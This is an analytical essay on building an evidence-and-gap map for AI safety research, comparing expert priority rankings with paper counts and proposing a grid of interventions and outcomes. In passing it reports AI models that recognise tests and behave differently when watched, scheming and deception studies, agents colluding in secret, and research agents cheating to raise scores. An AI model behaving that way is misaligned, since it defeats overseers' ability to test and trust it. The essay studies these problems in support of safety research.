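The ranking is also dated. About three quarters of the safety papers in the conference count come from conferences held in 2025 or 2026, so most appeared after the panel had judged where $10 million would help. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 22 items on control from a single year that began just before the survey opened, so anyone who rated control in January 2025 was rating a younger field. Updating the ranking is harder than updating the count, because it means persuading dozens of busy people to answer again.

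### Where the panel and the papers overlap

The ranking and the counts share a source and some contributors, so they are not independent evidence. O'Brien and colleagues took most of their first list from a 2024 review by Anwar and colleagues of unsolved problems in the safety of large language models, then revised it after talking to about 15 specialists. Delaney and colleagues had used the same review as one of seven main sources for their categories. Two of the three people who made the company map also gave feedback on the survey.

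The team also used the literature to choose its experts. For each sub-area, it found papers that were good examples of the work and invited their first authors and some of their co-authors. This was a sensible way to find people who knew the subject, but it couldn't find experts on a topic with no papers, and such a topic probably wouldn't have been on the list anyway. Respondents proposed 16 research directions that the list had missed, which shows that experts can identify gaps in such a list, but nobody rated those 16.

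This affects how much weight to give the agreement on multi-agent safety. The review by Anwar and colleagues covers risks from interactions between AI systems, and its influence could explain why both IAPS teams had a category for the subject, and perhaps why some respondents thought it important. It can't explain why the conferences have published so few papers on the subject, so the evidence that the gap exists is more independent than the evidence that it matters.

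Despite the shared origin, the panel did not simply repeat the literature. Circuit analysis and learning from AI feedback were the most published subjects, but the panel did not rank them at the top.

### What a study would be worth

Neither a paper count nor a promise score says whether one particular study is worth its cost. Economists have a simple way to think about this, called the value of information:

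value of a study = chance that it changes a decision × gain if it does − cost of the study

Suppose a company plans to run thousands of AI agents, along with a program that watches for agents secretly working together. Researchers could test the program for $1 million. There is a 20% chance they will find that it fails to catch these agents, and a 50% chance that the company would then switch to a better program, so the study has a 10% chance of changing the decision. If switching would avoid $30 million of damage, the study is worth 0.10 × $30 million − $1 million, or $2 million.

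The next table compares this study with two others. All the numbers are invented.

| Study | Papers already on the subject | Chance of changing a decision | Gain if it does | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program catch agents that work together in secret? | 0 | 10% | $30 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Do agents work together in a game that resembles no real use? | 0 | 1% | $30 million | $1 million | −$0.7 million |
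| Does a widely used safety filter block a new kind of attack? | 300 | 4% | $150 million | $1 million | $5 million |

The first two studies belong in the same empty cell, but only one is worth funding. The third belongs in a cell that already has many papers, yet it is worth the most because so many people rely on the filter. A funder who went by paper counts would choose one of the first two, with no way to tell which was worth funding.

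The paper count still belongs in the calculation. If a search found two sound tests of the same monitoring program, a third would be less likely to change the company's mind. If that chance fell from 10% to 2%, the study would lose $0.4 million. The specialists might not have known about the two tests, especially if they were published in another field.

People who know how companies make decisions would have to estimate the chances and gains, and they would mostly be guessing. A small error can reverse the answer. If the true chance for the first study were 3%, it would lose $0.1 million. The survey's ratings can't be used to fill in the formula either, because neither question covers whether anyone would act on the results. The formula is also better suited to research that tests something than to research that builds something. Much work on control aims to produce a new safeguard, and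 its main benefit would come from using the safeguard. The survey's importance question captures that kind of benefit more directly.

### Foresight and checking

Experts can recognise a danger before anyone has written much about it. The panel ranked multi-agent security eighth when the company map showed no papers on multi-agent safety. The multi-agent incidents that Anderson describes came after the survey had closed. A funder who followed the panel in early 2025 would have acted before those incidents, whereas waiting for the literature to grow would have meant acting late. This is only one success, and the subject was already in the review that the survey drew on. But no count of past papers could have provided the same warning, because the count can be small whether or not a danger later appears.

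The advantage of a paper count is that outsiders can check it. Readers of the company map pointed out missing papers, and anyone can look up why the conference team's model classified a safety paper as it did. But outsiders can't ask the three anonymous people behind a rating of 4.67 what they had in mind, or find out what the 462 researchers who didn't reply would have said.

### Gaps described in prose

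An expert panel can summarize the evidence instead of producing scores. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers know and where evidence is still missing. More than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated people to advise on it. The report is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may be harmed in the meantime.

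One gap it names is the shortage of systematic data on how common or serious AI-enabled scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are, though individual cases are well documented. This is more specific than "few papers on misuse", because a funder can see what to fund: a survey of how often these things happen. A grid of safety methods against outcomes would have no obvious place for such a survey, since the survey doesn't test a method.

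Reviewers can also use prose to describe problems with existing studies. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so pre-release tests may miss dangerous abilities. Tests for dangerous abilities take several of the top places in the IAPS ranking, but more tests of the same kind may add little if models behave differently when they recognise a test. The panel's sixth-ranked area, detecting hidden abilities, addresses this problem, and more people rated it than any other area in the top ten. A funder might therefore put it ahead of some areas with slightly higher scores.

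However, prose doesn't rank the gaps or show how much research surrounds each one. The gaps covered also depend on the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced systems, partly because a United Nations panel was covering broader concerns. A funder who consulted the 2026 edition and the IAPS ranking would find little on bias or privacy in either, because the report's editors had left those subjects to others and too few people had rated them for the IAPS ranking. At least two researchers, Micah Carroll and Daniel Kang, gave feedback on both projects, so the two groups of experts aren't separate.

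### How medicine compared priorities with research

*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) makes a more careful comparison of this kind in medicine. It compares patients’ and clinicians’ research priorities with the trials that researchers were running. The priorities came from the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that brings together patients, carers and clinicians to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition.

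Each of these partnerships starts with an open survey that asks people what questions they want research to answer. Staff then remove any question that an up-to-date, reliable systematic review has already answered, so that participants don't vote on it. A public vote cuts the list to 30 or fewer, and a workshop of patients, carers and clinicians chooses the top ten. The IAPS survey had no equivalent check against existing reviews.

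Crowe and colleagues took 149 priorities from 14 partnerships, on conditions that included asthma, stroke and schizophrenia. They also drew random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial clinical trials that were registered from 2003 to 2012 and recruited patients in Britain. Two of the team sorted the treatments in the priorities and the trials into the same categories. The table gives the share of treatments in each category, using the corrected figures for non-commercial trials from the paper's erratum.

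| Type of treatment | Priorities of patients and clinicians | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological treatments | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapy, social care, diet and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Drug companies predictably test mostly drugs, but even in non-commercial trials, drugs had twice the share that they had in the priorities. Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions never occur to researchers, and that drug trials are easier to design than physiotherapy trials. In the asthma partnership, patients and clinicians strongly supported research on breathing exercises, and a funder then paid for a trial. A leading respiratory researcher said the topic would never have emerged as such a popular one without those patients and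 clinicians.

The size of the mismatch is less certain than the table suggests. The trials apparently came from all of medicine, while the 14 partnerships included conditions such as tinnitus, cleft lip and pressure ulcers, for which drugs may be less relevant. The last row also includes priorities that didn't name a treatment, such as how to reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, some of which a drug might address. But an earlier study by Tallon and colleagues, which looked only at osteoarthritis of the knee, found the same preference for drugs among researchers. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent* (Jun, Manns and colleagues, 2015) also covered one group of patients, those on or nearing dialysis, and compared their priorities with published, registered and funded research.

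A similar study of AI safety could avoid most of the problems with comparing ranks and counts. Researchers would sort both the priorities and a random sample of research into the same categories, so nobody would have to guess whether "robustness" meant the same thing in both. The sample would need to include preprints, company documents and grants as well as conference papers. Two people would code each item without knowing how the panel had ranked its subject.

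Choosing the panel would be harder. The James Lind Alliance asks patients and clinicians, who will live with the results, while IAPS mostly asked researchers. Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, 84% came from machine learning or computer science, and only one worked mainly for a government. A closer equivalent to patients and clinicians would be the officials who regulate AI, the company staff who decide whether to release a model, and the hospitals and banks that use it.

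Even then, a mismatch would be harder to interpret than in medicine. Patients have direct experience of their illness, so researchers have good reason to listen when patients say that fatigue matters more to them than pain. Nobody has comparable experience of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so if the study found that researchers were neglecting what the panel had ranked highest, a funder would still have to ask the panel for its reasons and judge whether they were good.

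## What a map of AI safety interventions and outcomes would require

A member of an online forum for effective altruists proposed an evidence and gap map for AI safety and posted a mock-up of the grid. Its 13 rows were policies that might speed up or slow down AI progress, such as subsidies, treaties and military intervention. Its three columns were data, algorithms and computing power. Each cell contained a rating of the evidence as low, medium or high, but the writer told readers that these ratings were made up.

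The columns are the weak part of the mock-up. Developers use data, algorithms and computing power to build AI systems. A treaty that reduced their computing power would count as having an effect in the third column, but a reader still wouldn't know whether it had made anyone safer. One commenter thought such maps could be useful where people agreed on the outcomes they wanted, but wasn't sure what those would be in AI safety. Until people agree, the commenter suggested, a simpler map might at least help them find out whether anyone had already tried an idea.

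The maps of company and conference papers are of this simpler kind. The conference topics mix methods, such as alignment training, with problems, such as deception, so a paper about training a model to be less deceptive belongs under two topics. In a grid of interventions and outcomes, that paper would go in the cell where the training row meets the deception column.

A grid would also show what researchers had measured. A funder can't tell from the number of interpretability papers how many tested whether interpretability helps anyone catch a deceptive model. The others may be good research, but they wouldn't help a company decide whether to rely on interpretability when it checks its next model.

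### A source of rows

The rows could come from a list of proposed safeguards. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, lists 831 "mitigations", or actions meant to make harm from AI less likely or less serious. It takes them from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers, and sorts them into four categories and 23 subcategories.

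| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory | Smallest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) | Staged deployment (8) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) | Conflict of interest protections (8) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) | Third-party access; user rights (19 each) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) | Model alignment (9) |
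| Not classified | 16 | | |

These numbers count proposed mitigations and don't show how many have been tested. They also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. An American government profile supplied 203 of the mitigations and a British government paper supplied 170, so two of the 13 documents account for 45% of the total.

Model alignment has only nine mitigations, although alignment training is the second largest subject in the conference data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the work, highlights this shortage because the team considers alignment fundamental to preventing catastrophe. But the shortage is in the policy documents, and a funder would be wrong to read it as a shortage of research.

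Saeri and colleagues say they did not evaluate how well the mitigations work, what they cost or how they affect one another. The database does link mitigations to supporting evidence, which mapmakers could use as a starting point. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also instructs AI assistants that use its website to keep the mitigations separate from evidence about their effectiveness.

The subcategories would need some revision before they could serve as rows. Model alignment groups several quite different training methods, so its row would collect studies without showing which methods they tested. Risk management is so broad that it includes both engineering analysis and rules for buying software.

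Testing and auditing make a model safer only if someone acts on the results, so a study of testing might measure what share of known faults the testers found. A study of training would measure how much the model's behaviour changed. If the map put both kinds of study in a single "safety" column, the counts would mean very little.

The documents could also help mapmakers decide which cells make sense. Seven of the 13 explicitly link mitigations to the risks they are meant to reduce. Such a link shows that someone considered the pairing plausible, though not that the mitigation works. The documents are an incomplete source, because the team chose well-known ones instead of searching systematically, and most concern the companies that build the most advanced systems. A hospital that buys an AI product would find fewer actions in the list that it could take itself.

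### Laws and policies

The same initiative has mapped laws, standards and other governance documents. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot on documents from an archive kept by CSET, the Georgetown research centre. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's 2026 update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, puts the total at over 1,000.

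Six documents are a small sample of a thousand, even though each one needs many separate judgements. A model could do well on those six and still misread a type of document not among them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* says that systematic validation is under way and that its developers use spot checks in the meantime.

Fewer documents cover AI welfare and multi-agent risks than any other subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its models tend to count a document as covering a risk when it merely uses the language of governance. That bias would inflate the counts, so it can't explain why the counts for these two subjects are low. The choice of documents might explain it, since most are proposals from the American federal government.

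A law that mentions a risk doesn't necessarily reduce it, so these documents couldn't fill the cells of a grid. But they could show researchers which rules exist and could be evaluated. Burchett's team did something similar when it compared reviews of digital addiction programmes with the programmes in use. A funder could filter the governance map for laws already in force, then look for studies of their effects.

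### An example grid

The forum commenter was right that the field hasn't settled on one outcome, but a grid can have several columns. People who disagree about which matters most can still agree on how to measure each one. Five would be enough for a small example:

- **Deceptive behaviour:** how often a model misleads people in tests.
- **Harmful compliance:** how often it helps with dangerous requests.
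- **Loss of usefulness:** how much worse it gets at ordinary tasks, or how many more harmless requests it refuses.
- **Persistence:** how much of an improvement remains after the developer trains the model for something else.
- **Harm in use:** what happens to people outside the tests, or what they manage to do with the system.

In the grid below, a question mark means only that no search for studies was done for this example. A dash marks a pairing of intervention and outcome that makes little sense.

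| Intervention | Deceptive behaviour | Harmful compliance | Loss of usefulness | Persistence | Harm in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 2 studies | 2 studies | 1 study | ? | ? |
| Filters on requests and answers | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Monitoring of AI agents | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Staged release | — | — | ? | — | ? |
| Incident reporting rules | — | — | — | — | ? |

Even the dashes are debatable. A reporting rule might affect deception, for example, if incident reports led a developer to retrain a deceptive model.

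The first row includes "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (September 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Coders could assign it a row and a column from the title alone, because deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers, and scheming is a kind of deception. They would need the full paper to decide whether it belongs in other columns.

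The second study covers more of the row. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do the research. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model out of one kind of bad behaviour, and tested them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The team repeated this for ten failures, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

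For all ten, the best method did better than no training on tests the agents had never seen. The team also used Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. This puts the study in the columns for deceptive behaviour and harmful compliance.

It also belongs under loss of usefulness, though the evidence there is thinner. The team tested general knowledge, maths and following instructions, and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. The intervals can overlap even when a model has become slightly worse, so this rule could miss small losses. The tests would also miss damage to other skills, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

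The study doesn't belong under persistence because the team did not check whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks. This omission matters because developers often train a model further, and a funder who saw only a count of studies by topic could not notice it.

### What to record about each study

The agents tried to close as much as possible of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one:

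share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Suppose training reduces one model's rate of lying from 40% to 20% and another's from 2% to 1%. Both rates fall by half, but the first model still lies in one test out of five. Coders should therefore record the rates before and after training as well as the improvement.

They would also need codes for study design, model generation and developer authorship:

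| Code | What coders would record | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | What the researchers compared, and whether they used the final test to choose the method | The same model with and without the training; a separate audit in the main experiments |
| Model generation | Each model's name, size and release date | Five open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), some larger open models, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 |
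| Developer authorship | Who wrote the study, who made the models and who checked the results | Two of the three authors have Anthropic affiliations; most of the models came from other developers; an Anthropic model checked for cheating |

Comparison groups are easier to get in AI safety research than in development research. Someone studying latrines has to find similar villages to compare, while an AI researcher can copy a model, train one copy and leave the other alone. People coding studies for the map should therefore focus less on whether a study has a comparison group and more on whether its result holds outside the tests it used.

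One paper can also contain experiments that need different codes. In the main experiments, nobody used Petri to choose the training methods, so it was an independent check. In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri to decide which methods were best. Their version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit was no longer independent, and a single code for the whole paper would hide that difference.

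Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans worked on, although each human had only one attempt and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. The intervention in that comparison is automated research rather than a kind of training, so it would need its own row.

In the second study of harmful compliance, *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built another automated agent. It reduced jailbreaks, and also political bias and sycophancy, but the example grid has no columns for those last two. This study and Chen's both came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, so the cell contains two studies but no evidence from an unconnected group. A reader would learn this only from the authorship code.

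The two studies under deceptive behaviour may not measure the same thing. Chen and colleagues tested whether a model under pressure states something it knows to be false, but a scheming model might say nothing false and behave well until it thinks nobody is watching. A reviewer might be unable to combine the results, so a real map should divide this column.

Coders should also record whether researchers checked that the model hadn't just become better at recognising tests. Chen's team made this check in its experiments on larger models and rejected methods that had that effect.

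### A trial that doesn't fit

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a large randomised trial that does not fit in the grid. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

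The trial has an intervention, a comparison group and a measured outcome, so software that looked for these features would probably include it. But the intervention was access to the chatbots, and the team chose versions without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured a hazard without testing any protection against it. If someone put it in the row for filters, a hurried reader might take the similar completion rates as evidence that filters work.

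Hazard studies are probably best kept in a separate layer of the map, where they would help a funder judge which columns matter, much as weather records did for climate research. A similar trial could fit the main grid, under filters and harm in use, if one group used chatbots with the classifiers on and another used them with the classifiers off. So few people finished the core tasks in the earlier trial that a new one would need far more than 153 participants or an easier goal, perhaps growing cells, which more than half of each group managed.

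Hazard studies also show the risk of using one outcome as a proxy for another. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory trial found no such increase in completed work.

The two results don't flatly contradict each other. So few people finished the laboratory tasks that the data is compatible with chatbots multiplying the success rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62. People with chatbots also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. Still, a map that treated correct answers on a computer as a measure of laboratory skill would have misled its readers.

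### Preprints, system cards and automated experiments

A map of AI safety would have to include preprints, because waiting for journals would make it out of date from the start. But authors revise preprints, and sometimes several versions are available at once. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, is another version of Chen's study. Its abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", while the other version's abstract says "largely preserving".

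A coder who searched by title could count this paper's versions as two studies. A coder who read only the abstract could code the effect on usefulness differently depending on the version. The map should have one record per study, link to every version, and state which version the coders used.

System cards need a stricter inclusion rule. They often report how a finished model did on many tests, but not how it would have done without a particular safeguard, so the results don't show what any intervention achieved. Mapmakers could include only experiments that compare results with and without an intervention, and mark them as the developer's own reports. If a card gives too little detail to judge the method, the map should record that too. The map would still miss anything companies keep private.

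A newer problem is that AI agents can produce studies faster than people can read them. Chen's agents proposed 1,601 training methods and wrote a short paper about each, with an abstract and references. That is more than two thirds as many papers as the safety papers the conference team found since 2019. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150.

If a map counted each method as a study, one project could make safety training look like the best-studied subject in the field. It would be better to count the project once and keep the individual methods in a database. Someone would also have to check the methods for cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, usually because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

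### Harms that nobody has observed

Nobody can count the catastrophes that a safeguard has prevented, so an AI safety map has to use earlier outcomes, such as scores on deception tests. Water researchers can check whether an early outcome like more handwashing reduces illness, but no one can yet check whether a lower deception score makes a catastrophe less likely. The map should therefore label the columns for these earlier outcomes as proxies and give any evidence that each one predicts real harm.

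Even before a real case of deception occurs, the map could include experiments with model organisms, which here are models that researchers have trained to deceive. The results of these experiments are still uncertain, because planted deception may be easier to find than deception that arose by accident.

Reports of real incidents can also reveal harms that the grid has no column for, but they can't fill a cell because they don't show what would have happened with a different safeguard. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tracks incidents and uses language models to classify the reports. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared the models' ratings of ten incidents with the consensus of human experts.

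Some failures have no test. Chen and colleagues point out that these may be new or may have seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark. They suggest training a model on the history of past systems to predict which failures will appear in the next generation, though nobody has shown that this would work.

In the meantime, mapmakers could publish the grid with a list of the outcomes that nobody knows how to measure. A funder could then pay for a test of one of these outcomes first and for studies of safeguards later. Otherwise, automated research may make the imbalance worse, since agents like Chen's need a score to optimize and will add studies mainly where good tests already exist.

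### Theoretical work

Many theoretical papers don't measure anything. Few of the mathematical papers on agent foundations, for example, would fit in a cell of the map. Mapmakers could assign each one to the interventions it might someday support, but the map would then list studies under interventions they hadn't tested.

A searchable catalogue like those of environmental scientists would suit this work better. It could record what each paper claims, what it assumes, who has checked the argument and whether any experiment has followed. A funder could use it to find, for example, promising proofs that depend on untested assumptions. If researchers try a method based on the theory on a real model, that experiment would go in the grid, with a link back to the theory.

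The record of who has checked an argument may be the map's most important entry. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. AI agents doing this work could produce convincing results with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents noticed. Developers would then be confident that a system was safe when it wasn't, even if no agent had tried to deceive them. Counting papers would make this worse, because ten papers that share a mistake look like more support than one.

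### Results that age

Evidence on AI safety interventions may go out of date faster than evidence on something like a water filter, which probably still works if it worked in 2018. A training method that worked on a 2024 model may fail on its successor, and the hazard may change as well. The biology trial used chatbots from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks also become too easy as models improve, and researchers then have to adapt them.

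An AI safety map would need a much shorter age limit than the four years 3ie allowed for reviews, and would have to apply it to individual studies too. It might count a cell as current only if someone had tested the intervention on a model released in the past year. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, but readers could change it if the map recorded each model's release date.

Mapmakers should keep the older studies. If a training method reduced deception by 80% in one generation of models, 60% in the next and 30% in the one after that, a developer would learn more from the decline than from the latest figure alone. Chen and colleagues repeated their tests on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they started with. This is useful evidence about size, but it doesn't show whether the results hold in a new generation, because the larger models were the same age as the smaller ones.

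Funders may therefore need to pay for repeat tests as often as for new studies. Chen and colleagues published their code, and each method needs only about half an hour of training on one chip, so other researchers could cheaply test the best methods on each new open model. But repeating the biology trial would take more than 150 people and eight weeks of laboratory work, and companies might release better models before it ended.
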